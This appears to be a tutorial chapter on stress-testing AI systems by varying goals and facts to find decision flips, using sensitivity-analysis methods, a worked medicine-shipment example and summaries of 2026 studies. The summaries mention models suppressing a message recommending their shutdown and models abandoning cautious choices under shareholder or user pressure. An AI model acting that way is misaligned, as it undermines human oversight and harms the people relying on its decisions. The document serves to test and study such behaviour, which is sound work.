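# How to search for changes in goals and facts that flip an AI system's decision

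## What it means to flip an AI decision by changing its goals or its facts

An AI system's decisions depend on its goals, meaning what it is trying to achieve and how much each aim counts, and on its beliefs about the world. The people who build or use the system are usually unsure about both. They may not know how it trades speed against safety, and the information it receives may be wrong or out of date. In one kind of stress test, a tester explores this uncertainty by changing the goals and facts, letting the system decide again, and looking for changes in its decision, called flips.

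Economists who appraise public projects use a simple form of the same test. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising proposals, tells officials to work out "switching values" for their preferred option. These are the levels that key variables would have to reach before the option was no longer worth its cost or another shortlisted option became better. Suppose a new rail line remains the preferred option unless passenger numbers fall to a fifth of the forecast. Officials then don't need to refine the forecast much. But if a shortfall of three per cent is enough to change the choice, the decision depends on the forecast being accurate.

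Flips in an AI system give the same kind of information. They show which uncertain assumptions a decision hangs on, and so what is worth checking before anyone relies on it. In AI safety they can also count against a specific claim. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research agenda from Google DeepMind, describe stress tests that start from an argument that a system is safe, pick out a property on which the argument relies, and search for counterexamples. If the argument says that a payments assistant always refers doubtful invoices to a person, then a version of its goals or facts in which it simply pays is a counterexample. (A search that finds none typically gives no strong guarantee.)

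Many flips are proper, such as when an agent stops a delivery because the goods now look damaged, so a flip alone does not show a fault. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues make this point about learned policies for simple games, one of which involves steering a car through highway traffic. In some traffic no driver could avoid a crash, so a crash after the tester has altered the traffic does not by itself show a bad decision. They therefore compare a situation with an easier one, such as the same road with fewer cars. A policy that gets through the harder version but crashes in the easier one has made an avoidable mistake.

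### A planner with an explicit utility function

The dependence on goals and beliefs is plainest in a planner, a program that scores each available action and takes the best. The standard account of how it should score them is expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, the theory has three components: a utility function, which gives every consequence a number; a probability function, which gives every event a number between 0 and 1; and a rule for combining them. If an action leads to consequence c1 when event E1 occurs, to c2 when E2 occurs, and so on, then

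expected utility = p(E1) × u(c1) + p(E2) × u(c2) + … + p(En) × u(cn).

The encyclopedia's example is a cook deciding whether to add one more egg to an omelet. A fresh egg makes a large omelet, and a rotten one ruins it. Leaving the egg out guarantees a small omelet. The cook's choice can change because the egg seems more likely to be rotten, or because the cook cares more about avoiding a ruined omelet.

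The prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) include a choice between two options. One loses 50 for certain. The other loses 300 if an event with probability 0.20 occurs, and nothing otherwise. The expected values are −50 and −60, so a planner that chooses the higher expected value takes the certain loss, by a margin of 0.20 × 300 − 50 = 10.

Two different edits reverse that choice. If the probability drops to 0.15, the lead becomes 0.15 × 300 − 50 = −5, and the planner accepts the risk. If the probability stays at 0.20 but the planner gives the loss only 0.8 of its former weight, the lead becomes 0.20 × 240 − 50 = −2, and the planner again accepts the risk. The probability is a *world-state factor*, as a price would be, because changing it changes what is true about the system's situation or what the system is told is true. The weight on the loss is a *goal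 factor*, as the importance of money would be, because changing it changes what the system is trying to achieve or how much each aim counts.

Two smaller edits can flip the decision together even when neither does alone. Lowering only the probability, to 0.18, leaves a lead of 4, and so does lowering only the weight, to 0.9. With both edits, the lead falls to 0.18 × 270 − 50 = −1.4, which flips the decision. Cases like this cause most of the difficulty in searching for flips.

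Expected utility theory is not the only theory of decision-making, and others treat risk or imprecise probabilities differently, but a search for flips does not depend on it being right. The tester needs only a system that takes in goals and facts and returns a decision.

### A language model that takes its goals and situation from text

A language model has no utility function that a tester can open and edit. Its goals come from training and from instructions in the prompt, and its facts come largely from the prompt's description of the situation, so the tester edits sentences in the prompt instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether a new sentence about how bad an outcome would be acts like a new utility, and whether a new sentence about the evidence acts like a new probability.

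In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden culprit in the game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then checked whether one number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, these predictions put 80 to 95% of comparisons in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

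Some of the prompts gave a numerical goal by specifying that a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm. If the model believes the patient is ill with probability p, then doing nothing has an expected loss of p × r and acting has an expected loss of 1 − p. Acting is better when p × r exceeds 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(r + 1). This threshold is 20% when r = 4 and 10% when r = 9. A model that puts the probability at 15% should therefore decline to test the patient when r = 4 and order the test when r = 9, so changing the goal flips the decision even though the evidence is identical. Changing the facts can produce the same flip if r stays at 4 and new evidence raises the probability from 15% to 25%.

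Smolin and Wilder plotted the thresholds of three models. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed values. Weaker models' thresholds were further from those values and shifted when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a bet instead of as costs. A tester can flip such a model's decision by rewording a factor without changing its value.

Goals and facts are also less separate in practice than in the formula. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer, then used the decisions to infer what penalties the models appeared to be applying. Some prompts stated the penalty for each error, and others gave the probability of illness. The penalty prompts appeared to change the models' penalties but not their beliefs, and predictions based on that assumption had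 a correlation of 0.91 with the actual improvements. For the probability prompts, predictions that held the penalties fixed failed (a correlation of −0.26), while predictions that let the penalties change as well did much better (0.75). Once a prompt included an explicit probability, the models acted as though deferring carried a larger penalty, which means that a fact had altered their effective goals.

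These were models from 2025, and newer ones may separate the two better. Even so, it seems safest to classify a factor by what the tester edits and not to claim anything about what changes inside the model. Yamin and colleagues also point out that the same choice can be consistent with different costs if the beliefs differ. A planner that refuses to pay the 50 may assign the event a low probability or give the loss little weight, and one decision isn't enough to tell which.

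*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives some idea of which edits matter. It varied 12 features of 11 simulated work settings across 23 language models and collected 628,653 samples, measuring how often a model did something its human principals would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. Giving the AI a stated goal and setting up a conflict between its values and people's had effects that were among the largest. The first is a change to the AI's goals, while the second is partly a fact about the people. Whether the forbidden action would achieve anything, which is purely a fact about the world, made little difference. The researchers caution that their scenarios conveyed this fact more subtly than the conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs, so the difference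 in prominence may explain part of the gap.

### Points, runs and the flip region

A *factor* is one thing that the tester varies, such as the weight of a goal or a fact in the scenario. The word is just as broad in sensitivity analysis, the field that studies how a model's output depends on its inputs. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (2023), a factor can be an input value, a parameter or a constraint. The *baseline* is the unchanged goals and facts, together with the decision the system makes under them. The *dimension*, written d, is the number of factors.

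The *perturbation space* is the set of all combinations of factor values that the test allows, and each combination is a *point* in that space. If each factor has a lowest and a highest value, the space is a rectangle for two factors and a box for three. The same idea applies to twelve factors, although the space can't be drawn.

A *run* is one execution of the system at one point. A deterministic planner needs only one run per point, but a language model usually samples its output at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting text, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes such behaviour in a standard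 way, in which the agent picks each option with a probability that rises with the option's expected utility. When two options have nearly equal expected utility, the agent picks one on some runs and the other on the rest, so a tester needs several runs per point.

The *margin* measures how strongly the system favours its baseline decision. In the choice between paying 50 and risking 300, the margin was the lead of 10. The decision flips when the margin falls below zero, but not when it is exactly zero. The *flip region* is the part of the perturbation space where the decision differs from the baseline decision. Sensitivity analysts have long worked with similar regions. For example, Monte Carlo filtering draws random points and sorts the outputs by whether they fall inside a region of interest. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) describes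 methods for measuring how much each factor influences whether an output falls in such a region.

A tester does not know beforehand whether the flip region exists, where it lies, or how large it is. The tester can look for it in three main ways. A *one-at-a-time design* changes a single factor from the baseline and restores it before changing the next. A *chain* moves through a sequence of points, adding or altering one change at each step and keeping the rest. A *space-filling design* spreads points evenly over the whole perturbation space.

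### A medicine shipment: send or hold

For example, an agent at a medicine depot might have to either send a shipment to a clinic now or hold it for inspection. At the baseline, it sends the shipment. The tester is unsure about twelve things, so d = 12.

Four of them are goal weights, which count relative to a fixed weight on prompt delivery: saving money (x1), protecting patients from a bad batch (x2), obeying inspection rules (x3) and avoiding wasted stock (x4). The other eight are facts:

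- x5: how strong the signs of damage to the batch are
- x6: how readily a nearby laboratory can test it
- x7: how much stock the clinic has left
- x8: how often the supplier's earlier batches failed inspection
- x9: how bad the weather is along the route
- x10: how soon the next flight leaves
- x11: how reliable the depot's cold store is
- x12: how long the patients can safely wait

Each factor runs from −1, the lowest value the test allows, to +1, the highest, with 0 at the baseline. Mapping these numbers to real weights and sentences takes some care, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that mapping. Two versions of the agent share these twelve factors but use different decision rules.

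**Case A: many small effects.** The margin is

3 − 0.5 × (x1 + x2 + … + x12).

The margin is 3 at the baseline. For every factor, +1 is the adverse direction, which pushes the agent towards holding. That includes the weight on money, because sending now means paying for an express flight. If all twelve factors are set to 0.4, they add up to 4.8, the margin is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, and the agent still sends. When they are all set to 0.6, they add up to 7.2, the margin is 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the agent holds, even though no single factor is near its limit.

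**Case B: a specific combination.** The laboratory charges a high fee, so holding the batch is expensive. The agent holds it only if the signs of damage are strong (x5 above 0.5), the laboratory is readily available (x6 above 0.5) and the weight on money is low (x1 below −0.5). Otherwise it sends the batch. At x1 = −0.8, x5 = 0.7 and x6 = 0.9, with the other nine factors at 0, all three conditions are met and the decision flips from send to hold. If x6 falls to 0.4, the agent sends the batch, however badly damaged it looks.

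The flip regions of the two agents have very different shapes. In Case A, the region contains every point where the twelve values add up to more than 6, so a large change in one factor can have the same effect as small changes in several others. In Case B, every condition must be met, but the nine remaining factors can take any value. When every factor is at +1, the decision flips in Case A, where the margin is 3 − 6 = −3, the lowest it can reach. In Case B, the agent still sends the shipment at that point because its weight on money is too high for it to pay for the test.

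## Choosing the factors, their ranges and a test for a flip

The medicine depot example came with twelve factors, each on a scale from −1 to +1. With a real system, the tester has to choose the factors, set how far each may move, turn the numbers into weights and sentences, and decide what counts as a flip. These choices define the perturbation space, and a search can't find flips outside it.

### Listing the factors and merging some

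It helps to list goal factors and world-state factors separately. The goal factors include every aim and priority in the system's instructions, and any aims it may have picked up in training. The world-state factors are the facts an expert would ask about before making the same decision, and how far the system can trust the reports it receives.

The factors can be of very different kinds. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, varied twelve. A stated goal was either present or absent, while the threat to the AI had three possible values, instructions about acting independently had five, and claims about whether anyone can read the AI's reasoning had eight. They also varied the calendar date and the amount of irrelevant text, which should make little difference. A decision that flips with the date therefore suggests that the system is reacting to something other than its goals and the relevant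 facts. The researchers sampled from more than seven million possible combinations by choosing each factor's value at random, independently of the others.

The tester should merge factors that always change together. If every storm near the depot delays the next flight by about the same amount, weather (x9) and flight time (x10) are a single factor, and d falls from 12 to 11. But if a mechanical fault can also delay a flight on a clear day, the tester needs both factors.

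Merging factors that only *usually* move together can hide a flip. Suppose badly damaged batches tend to come from remote places with no laboratory nearby, so the tester merges x5 and x6 into one factor that sets x6 to the negative of x5. In Case B, the agent holds the batch only when x5 and x6 are both above 0.5, which is now impossible. This removes the whole flip region from the search, so it is safer to merge factors only when they must always move together.

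### Setting ranges from evidence

For a fact, the range can come from records, such as how far off past forecasts were or how often the supplier's batches failed in each of the last ten years. For a goal, it can come from the spread of opinion among the people entitled to set the goal. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of range to experts, such as a clinician who knows how much a patient's cholesterol readings realistically vary.

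The choice of range matters because widening it can create flips even when the agents stay the same. If the tester thinks every factor at the depot could plausibly run from −r to +r, the lowest margin in Case A is 3 − 6r. At r = 0.5 this is zero, so there are no flips, but at r = 0.6 it is −0.6. Case B has no flips at r = 0.5 either, because each of its three conditions needs a value beyond that. Its flip region fills 1/216 of the space at r = 0.75 and 1/64 at r = 1.

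Harikumar and colleagues look for the decision with the best worst-case outcome when an adversary can move certain variables by up to a distance ε. They prove that increasing ε can never raise a decision's worst-case value, because the larger set of perturbations contains every member of the smaller one. The same argument applies to the lowest margin in a perturbation space. Ranges that are too narrow therefore make a decision look safer than it is, while ranges that are too wide produce flips that people must spend time dismissing because the system will never meet those conditions.

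A partial remedy is to record how far each flip lies from the baseline. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) calculates a separate flip rate (the share of cases in which the answer changed) for each strength of perturbation. A reader who thinks the outer part of a range is unrealistic can then ignore the flips found there.

Ranges should usually extend in both directions from the baseline, even when one direction is obviously adverse. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save and added a short cue, such as a survey result, that favoured one group. In 17.7% of the statistically significant effects, the model chose the favoured group less often. A tester who had tried only the cue that was supposed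 to cause a flip would have missed these effects.

### Encoding goals as weights

People often describe goals as non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, the depot agent might give 0.4 to prompt delivery, 0.1 to money, 0.2 to protecting patients, 0.2 to inspection rules and 0.1 to avoiding waste. All the possible sets of weights form a shape called a simplex, which is a triangle for three goals and a tetrahedron for four. For five goals, the simplex has four dimensions, because the first four weights determine the fifth.

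The weights sum to 1, so changing one means changing at least one other. If the weight on patients rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the other four have to fall from a total of 0.8 to 0.6. The usual rule is to multiply each of them by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which lowers delivery to 0.3, money to 0.075, rules to 0.15 and waste to 0.075. If the agent now holds the shipment, the flip may be due to the greater weight on patients, the smaller weight on delivery, or both.

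The encoding used for the depot avoids the constraint by fixing the weight on delivery at 1 and measuring the other four against it. The baseline weights become 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and each can vary independently. Raising the weight on patients from 0.5 to 1.33 is the same change as the one above. A planner that picks the action with the highest weighted total will make the same decision under both encodings, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes the size of the margin but not its sign. A language model may decide differently under the two encodings. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study shifted their thresholds when the prompt presented the same payoffs differently, so a tester who puts weights into words should use one form throughout.

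The standard way to sample shares directly is to use the *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces random sets of weights that sum to one. It has a positive parameter α for each aim. To sample from it, the tester draws one number per aim from a gamma distribution (a standard distribution over positive numbers) with shape α, then divides each number by their total. When every α equals 1, the draws spread evenly over the simplex. Using ordinary uniform numbers instead of gamma draws would bunch the results around equal weights.

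A tester who wants to stay near the baseline can set each α to c times the baseline weight. The average draw is then the baseline itself, and a weight w has a standard deviation of

√(w × (1 − w) / (c + 1)).

The weight of 0.2 on patients has a standard deviation of about 0.12 when c = 10 and 0.056 when c = 50, so choosing c takes the place of choosing a range. When one weight is high in a Dirichlet draw, the others shrink on average in proportion to their parameters, as in the hand calculation.

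The more aims there are, the less often even sampling gives a particular aim more than half the total weight. With five aims, this happens in 1 draw out of 16, and with ten, in 1 out of 512. A tester who is worried that a single aim might come to dominate the system's decisions should add points near the corners of the simplex or use values of α below 1, which push draws towards the edges.

A language model's baseline weights are unknown, but they can be estimated roughly from its choices. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rank five stakeholders in eight business decisions, 50 times each, and converted the ranks into weights by awarding five points for first place down to one for last. The version without alignment training put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. The version with alignment training put shareholders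 first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The method is crude, since first place is always worth 5/15 of the total, however strongly the model favours that stakeholder. Still, the gap between the versions suggests that a tester should estimate the baseline separately for each model.

### Encoding facts

How a tester can search a fact's values depends on the type of fact. With a continuous fact, such as temperature or days of stock, the tester can try a value halfway between two others, such as six days of stock between two and ten. With an ordered fact, such as no damage, slight damage and severe damage, the tester can move up and down the scale, although the step from "none" to "slight" may affect the system's decision far more than the step from "slight" to "severe". Categorical facts, such as which of four companies supplied the batch, have no order, so the tester has to try each value.

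A decision can also flip at a sharp threshold in a continuous fact. In a loan scenario from *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), the rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. Raising the score to 700 should turn a refusal into an approval, but a tester who tried only 650, 665 and 675 would see no change. When the system's instructions contain a numerical rule, it makes sense to test values on both sides of the threshold.

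Testing a language model requires writing each factor's value as text, and that text may change more than the tester intended. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used another model to score their rewritten scenarios from 1 to 5 on how well they preserved the original facts, and rejected any that scored below 3. These scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62), so a person should read at least the prompts that produce flips.

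### Excluding impossible combinations

Some combinations of factor values make no sense. For example, a storm can't have closed the airport if the next flight leaves in ten minutes. A flip at such a point isn't useful evidence about the system, and a language model may be responding to the contradiction rather than to the factors.

However, the system's inputs can describe situations that are impossible in the world. An outdated timetable can list a departure during a storm, so the agent may well receive contradictory messages. The tester should exclude a combination only if it could not appear in the system's inputs.

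Exclusions disrupt standard designs, which assume that any value of one factor can occur with any value of the others. Suppose a design tests good and bad weather with an early and a late flight, making four combinations. Excluding the combination of bad weather and an early flight leaves three, and bad weather then occurs only with a late flight. The two now have a correlation of 0.5, which makes their effects harder to separate. The tester also can't find out whether the effect of bad weather depends on the flight time, because that comparison needs the missing combination.

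Excluded combinations also restrict the order of changes in a chain. To get from good weather and an early flight to bad weather and a late one, the tester has to delay the flight first, because changing the weather first would produce the excluded combination of bad weather and an early flight. In a space-filling design, deleting the impossible points leaves fewer points than planned and can make their spacing uneven. Random sampling works better because the tester can draw from the full space, discard impossible points and keep drawing, and the remaining points still spread evenly over the allowed space. Ten unrelated rules that each exclude 20% of the space leave only about 11% of it, so the tester discards most draws, but this takes little work if it happens before the system runs.

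Redefining the factors is often simpler. The tester can replace weather and flight time with one categorical factor that lists the three possible combinations, or describe the flight by its delay after the weather clears.

### What the system returns: a choice, a rate or a margin

A bare choice is the least informative output. In Case A, setting all twelve factors to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 gives margins of 3, 1.8, 0.6 and −0.6. A tester who can read the margin sees it fall by 1.2 each time and can predict the flip. If the output is only the choice, the tester sees send, send, send and then hold. Before the hold, the tester can't tell whether a point is near the flip region or far from it, and so has no basis for choosing which direction to search.

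The *choice rate*, the share of repeated runs in which the system makes its baseline choice, falls between the two. It gives some warning when the choice varies between runs, but almost none when the choice is nearly always the same. In another of Park's experiments, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made the same choice in all 50 baseline runs of all 20 business scenarios. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 0.93, so the observed rate cannot distinguish a nearly fixed decision from one that changes in about one run in fifteen.

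A margin continues to vary in that region. For a language model that answers with a single word or letter, the tester can use the difference between the scores, called logits, that the model assigns to the two possible answers just before it samples one. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, call this the logit margin and average it over paraphrases and over both orders of the options, since a model may favour whatever comes first. If m is the margin for the baseline choice, the probability of that choice over the alternative is

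p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

or equivalently m = ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds. A margin of 6.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.999, 4.6 to 0.99, 2.2 to 0.9 and 0 to one half. A change that lowers the margin from 6.9 to 4.6 covers a third of the distance to a flip, yet ten runs at each point would probably show no difference. The scores need some care to extract. A model can write the digit 2 with or without a space before it, for instance, and *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) pools all such variants before taking the difference.

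Testers cannot always compute a margin, because many commercial models do not provide token scores. If the model reasons before it answers, the score of the final token depends on the reasoning in that run, so the tester still has to average over runs. If a system applies hard rules, as the agent in Case B does, its margin may hardly move until the last condition is met.

The prompt used to read the margin may also differ from the situation that the tester cares about. Jaipersaud and Creager found that in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, the choice read from the token scores almost perfectly predicted the action the model then took through a software tool. But adding a fictional story around the same dilemma moved the model's preferences towards refusing to do harm, while largely preserving their order. So a short prompt might correctly rank points by how close they are to a flip but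 still misplace the flip itself.

A system that responds freely may also do neither of the expected things. Suppose the depot agent sends the shipment in 20 runs, holds it in 5, and asks a supervisor in 25. It sends the shipment in 80% of the runs in which it decides, but in only 40% of all runs. Jaipersaud and Creager distinguish these two rates, and in their simulated workplaces a low rate of harmful action came mostly from runs that never reached a decision. The tester has to decide in advance whether to treat asking the supervisor as a third decision, which can count as a flip, or to treat the run as having no result.

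### Random output and false flips

When a system's output is random, comparing one run at the baseline with one run elsewhere is a poor test for a flip. If the system makes its baseline choice 90% of the time at both points, the two runs will still disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) by chance. It is better to define a flip as a point where the true rate of the baseline choice is below one half, which is equivalent to a margin below zero on the log-odds scale. This definition compares the system with its own earlier decision, so it measures stability rather than correctness, as *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) notes about a similar measure.

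The tester never sees the true rate, only a sample. Suppose the test uses five runs per point and the true rate of the baseline choice is 0.9. A false flip requires at least three of the five runs to go the other way, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

The probability of a false flip is 0.86% per point, so a search of 200 points produces about 1.7 false flips. If the true rate is 0.7, the probability rises to 16% and the search produces about 33. A tester who reported them all would call the decision fragile even though the system's preference had never changed.

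Blandfort and colleagues measured this kind of noise. They ran each comparison eight times, repeated the eight runs with identical prompts, and checked whether the majority choice changed. It changed in 1.8% of comparisons in the rescue task and 4.1% in BBQ, a test of social bias. Decisions can still change when random sampling is turned off. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, set the sampling temperature of two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to zero, and 2 of 200 decisions changed on an exact repeat.

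The remedy is to retest every apparent flip with fresh runs and to judge it on those runs alone. At a true rate of 0.7, 25 new runs show a false majority only 1.7% of the time. The 33 false flips would shrink to fewer than one, at a cost of 825 runs, whereas giving all 200 points 25 runs would take 5,000. (How best to divide runs between searching and retesting depends on the whole budget.)

The new runs have to be analysed on their own because the search selected these points for their unusual results. Järviniemi and colleagues warn of the same problem in scenario design. Suppose researchers keep altering a scenario until a model misbehaves, then remove a threat to the model and see less misbehaviour. Removing the threat may not have caused the drop, because an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their alterations on randomly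 chosen combinations of factors instead of the one most likely to produce the behaviour.

Retesting apparent flips does not find the flips that the first pass missed. If the true rate of the baseline choice is 0.45, the decision has flipped, but five runs will still show a majority for the baseline 41% of the time. Points that split three to two should get more runs, whichever choice won.

More runs cannot correct for the effect of wording, however, because changing a fact in a prompt also changes the words, and either may cause the flip. So the tester should also run *neutral rewordings* of the baseline, which keep every goal and fact the same, and count how often the decision changes. If neutral rewordings flip it about as often as the changes under test, the test has not shown that those changes have an effect of their own. A flip that matters should also recur when the tester expresses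 the changed fact in several ways. One of Blandfort and colleagues' results passed this check. When a user said they would prefer to save old people, GPT-5.2 chose the young *more* often than its usual 57%, and it did so under the original wording and all ten variants.

### How often decisions reversed in 2026 studies

Park's main experiment used the majority definition. Each of the 20 business scenarios offered a cautious option and a more commercial one, such as halting food production over rising contamination or continuing while levels remained legal. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and counted a reversal if the cautious option fell below half of 50 runs. Only scenarios in which the model had favoured caution at the baseline were eligible. The rates were:

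- Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training: 20 of 30 (66.7%)
- the same model after training: 5 of 57 (8.8%)
- GPT-5 mini: 15 of 60 (25.0%)
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 1 of 60 (1.7%)

The first figure probably includes some noise. The untrained model chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average in its eligible scenarios. At that rate, about one set of 50 runs in ten would have the cautious option chosen less than half the time by chance, even without pressure.

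Park also calculates how far a model's behaviour must move before it reverses. If the baseline choice has rate p, the distance to an even split, measured by a standard quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

−½ × ln(4 × p × (1 − p)).

This distance is 0.51 at p = 0.9, 1.61 at 0.99 and 2.76 at 0.999. In the trained Llama model, at least one of the three pressures reversed the decision in two of the four scenarios with distances below 0.3, and in none of the nine with distances above 1. The sample is small, but the results fit the idea that a baseline rate close to one half is an early sign of a flip.

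Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same pattern on a larger scale, with eleven commercial models and 240 short moral cases. They had a user disagree with a model's verdict and asked the model to answer again. As a control, they replayed the conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the share of answers that changed anyway. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger in cases where the model's own first answers had been divided than in cases where all 21 had agreed. Unanimity was no guarantee, though. Claude Sonnet 5 still moved by an average of 17.5 points in its unanimous cases. Those cases were so numerous that they supplied about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. (Twenty-one identical answers also leave room for a minority rate of up to 13%.)

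Hwang and colleagues show how much a neutral control can change the interpretation of a flip rate. They rewrote scenarios to emphasize a particular value without altering the facts, for example by describing the same online post either as unsafe for people or as a contested idea. Judged by the majority of ten samples, these rewrites flipped between 36% and 47% of decisions in three small open models. Ordinary paraphrases flipped 18% to 21.5%, so rewording alone could account for roughly half of those flips. Describing an option more vividly flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did. The researchers also recorded shifts in the choice rate that were too small to flip the decision, which can serve as a warning when token scores are unavailable.

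Chun and Elkins asked eight models to make decisions about loans, medical triage and grade appeals under explicit rules, and inserted either an emotional story or a neutral passage of nearly the same length. In 6,734 matched pairs of answers, 2.9% differed, split almost equally between the two directions. A system that departed at random from its usual answer 1.5% of the time would produce about as many differences. Because a low flip rate might only mean that a system ignores its input, the researchers also ran a control in which they changed a decisive fact, such as the credit score. The models then gave the correct new answer 82% of the time.

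The way a test selects its changes also affects the flip rate. Dutta and Moharir asked models to judge which of two answers was better and then challenged the verdict. Neutral requests to reconsider flipped none of 200 decisions. Challenges that always favoured the rejected answer flipped 49%, but those that favoured an answer chosen without regard to the verdict flipped only 19.4%. The 49% figure measures how often a determined opponent can overturn a verdict, so 19.4% is the closer estimate when the pressure could come from either side.

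## Changing one factor at a time

The simplest search for a flip is the one-at-a-time design. The tester first runs the system at the baseline, then moves one factor to its lowest value and runs it again, then does the same at that factor's highest value. Before moving on to the next factor, the tester restores the first one. Each factor adds two points to the baseline, so the whole design takes 2d + 1 points. The medicine depot has twelve factors and needs 25 points, or 125 runs if the agent's output is random and the tester makes five runs at each point. (A categorical factor needs one point for each value other than the baseline's.)

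The main advantage of this method is that each flip has one clear cause. Qian and Mahdi (2020) point out in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* that if the output changes when only one input has changed, that input must be responsible, at least at that point in the input space. If the depot agent holds the shipment after only the weather (x9) has changed, the tester knows which fact to check before relying on the decision. If five inputs had changed at once, the tester would still have to work out which of them mattered. Small departures from the baseline are also less likely to crash a simulation or, with a language model, to produce a scenario that contradicts itself.

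### Thresholds and slopes

If moving a factor to the end of its range flips the decision, the threshold lies between that value and the baseline. *Bisection* finds it by testing the halfway value, keeping the half that contains the change, and repeating. In Chun and Elkins's loan scenario, where a credit score of 672 should fail and 700 should pass, the lowest passing score could be any of 28 whole numbers. If the system follows the scenario's minimum of 680, it approves 686, refuses 679, and then approves 683, 681 and 680, so five tests find the threshold. For a continuous factor, ten tests narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width.

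Bisection can miss a flip if the decision changes more than once along the interval. An agent that holds the shipment at x7 = 0.5 but sends it at both 0 and 1 would show no flip at the ends of the range, so the tester would never start bisecting. Testing some intermediate values reduces this risk. Bisection can also go wrong because the agent's output is random. Near a threshold, the agent makes each choice about half the time, so a majority of five runs is often wrong, and a single wrong majority sends the search into the wrong part of the interval. Later steps test values closer to the threshold, so they need more runs than earlier ones.

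A tester who can read the margin can also use the same points to calculate its *slope*, which is the change in the margin divided by the change in the factor. Calculating the slope separately on each side of the baseline is useful because a difference between the two shows that the margin curves. In Case A, moving any factor to +1 lowers the margin from 3 to 2.5, and moving it to −1 raises the margin to 3.5, so the slope is −0.5 on both sides.

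A slope describes the system near the baseline and may be different elsewhere. Qian and Mahdi use the formula

Y = X1² + X2 × X3 + X4,

where each input runs from 0 to 1. They set all four inputs to 0.1 and raise them by 10% in turn. Y rises by 8.33% for X4, 1.75% for X1, and 0.83% for X2 or X3, which makes X4 look by far the most important. But if all four inputs start at 1, the same exercise gives 7% for X1 and 3.3% for each of the others.

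### No flips at the depot

Changing one factor at a time produces no flips in either version of the depot agent. In Case A, no single change takes the margin below 2.5. A single factor would have to reach 6 to bring the margin to zero, and the limit is 1. In Case B, moving x5 to +1 makes the signs of damage as strong as possible, but the laboratory's availability and the weight on money are still at 0, so the agent sends the shipment. Moving x6 or x1 alone fails to flip the decision for the same reason.

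A tester who records only the choice therefore sees 25 sends from each agent and can't tell them apart. A tester who reads the margin can predict the flip in Case A. The twelve drops of 0.5 add up to 6, which predicts a margin of −3 when every factor is at +1, and one more run at that point would confirm the flip. (Chains also use these slopes to decide which factor to change next.) In Case B, the margin may stay flat until the last condition is met. All twelve slopes are then zero, and adding them up wrongly predicts that there are no flips.

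### The ball and the cube

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, give a geometric argument against changing one factor at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) repeat it in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*. With three factors, the perturbation space is a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one factor to its limit reaches the middle of a face, but never a corner. These points all lie on the surface of the largest ball that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of the cube's volume.

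The ball's share shrinks quickly as the number of factors grows. For an even number of factors d, it is

π^(d/2) / (2^d × (d/2)!).

The ball fills 79% of the space for two factors, 0.25% for ten and 0.03% for the depot's twelve. Saltelli and colleagues conclude that a one-at-a-time design with ten factors leaves over 99.75% of the space unexplored. The method explores even less than the whole ball, because its points lie only on the lines through the centre.

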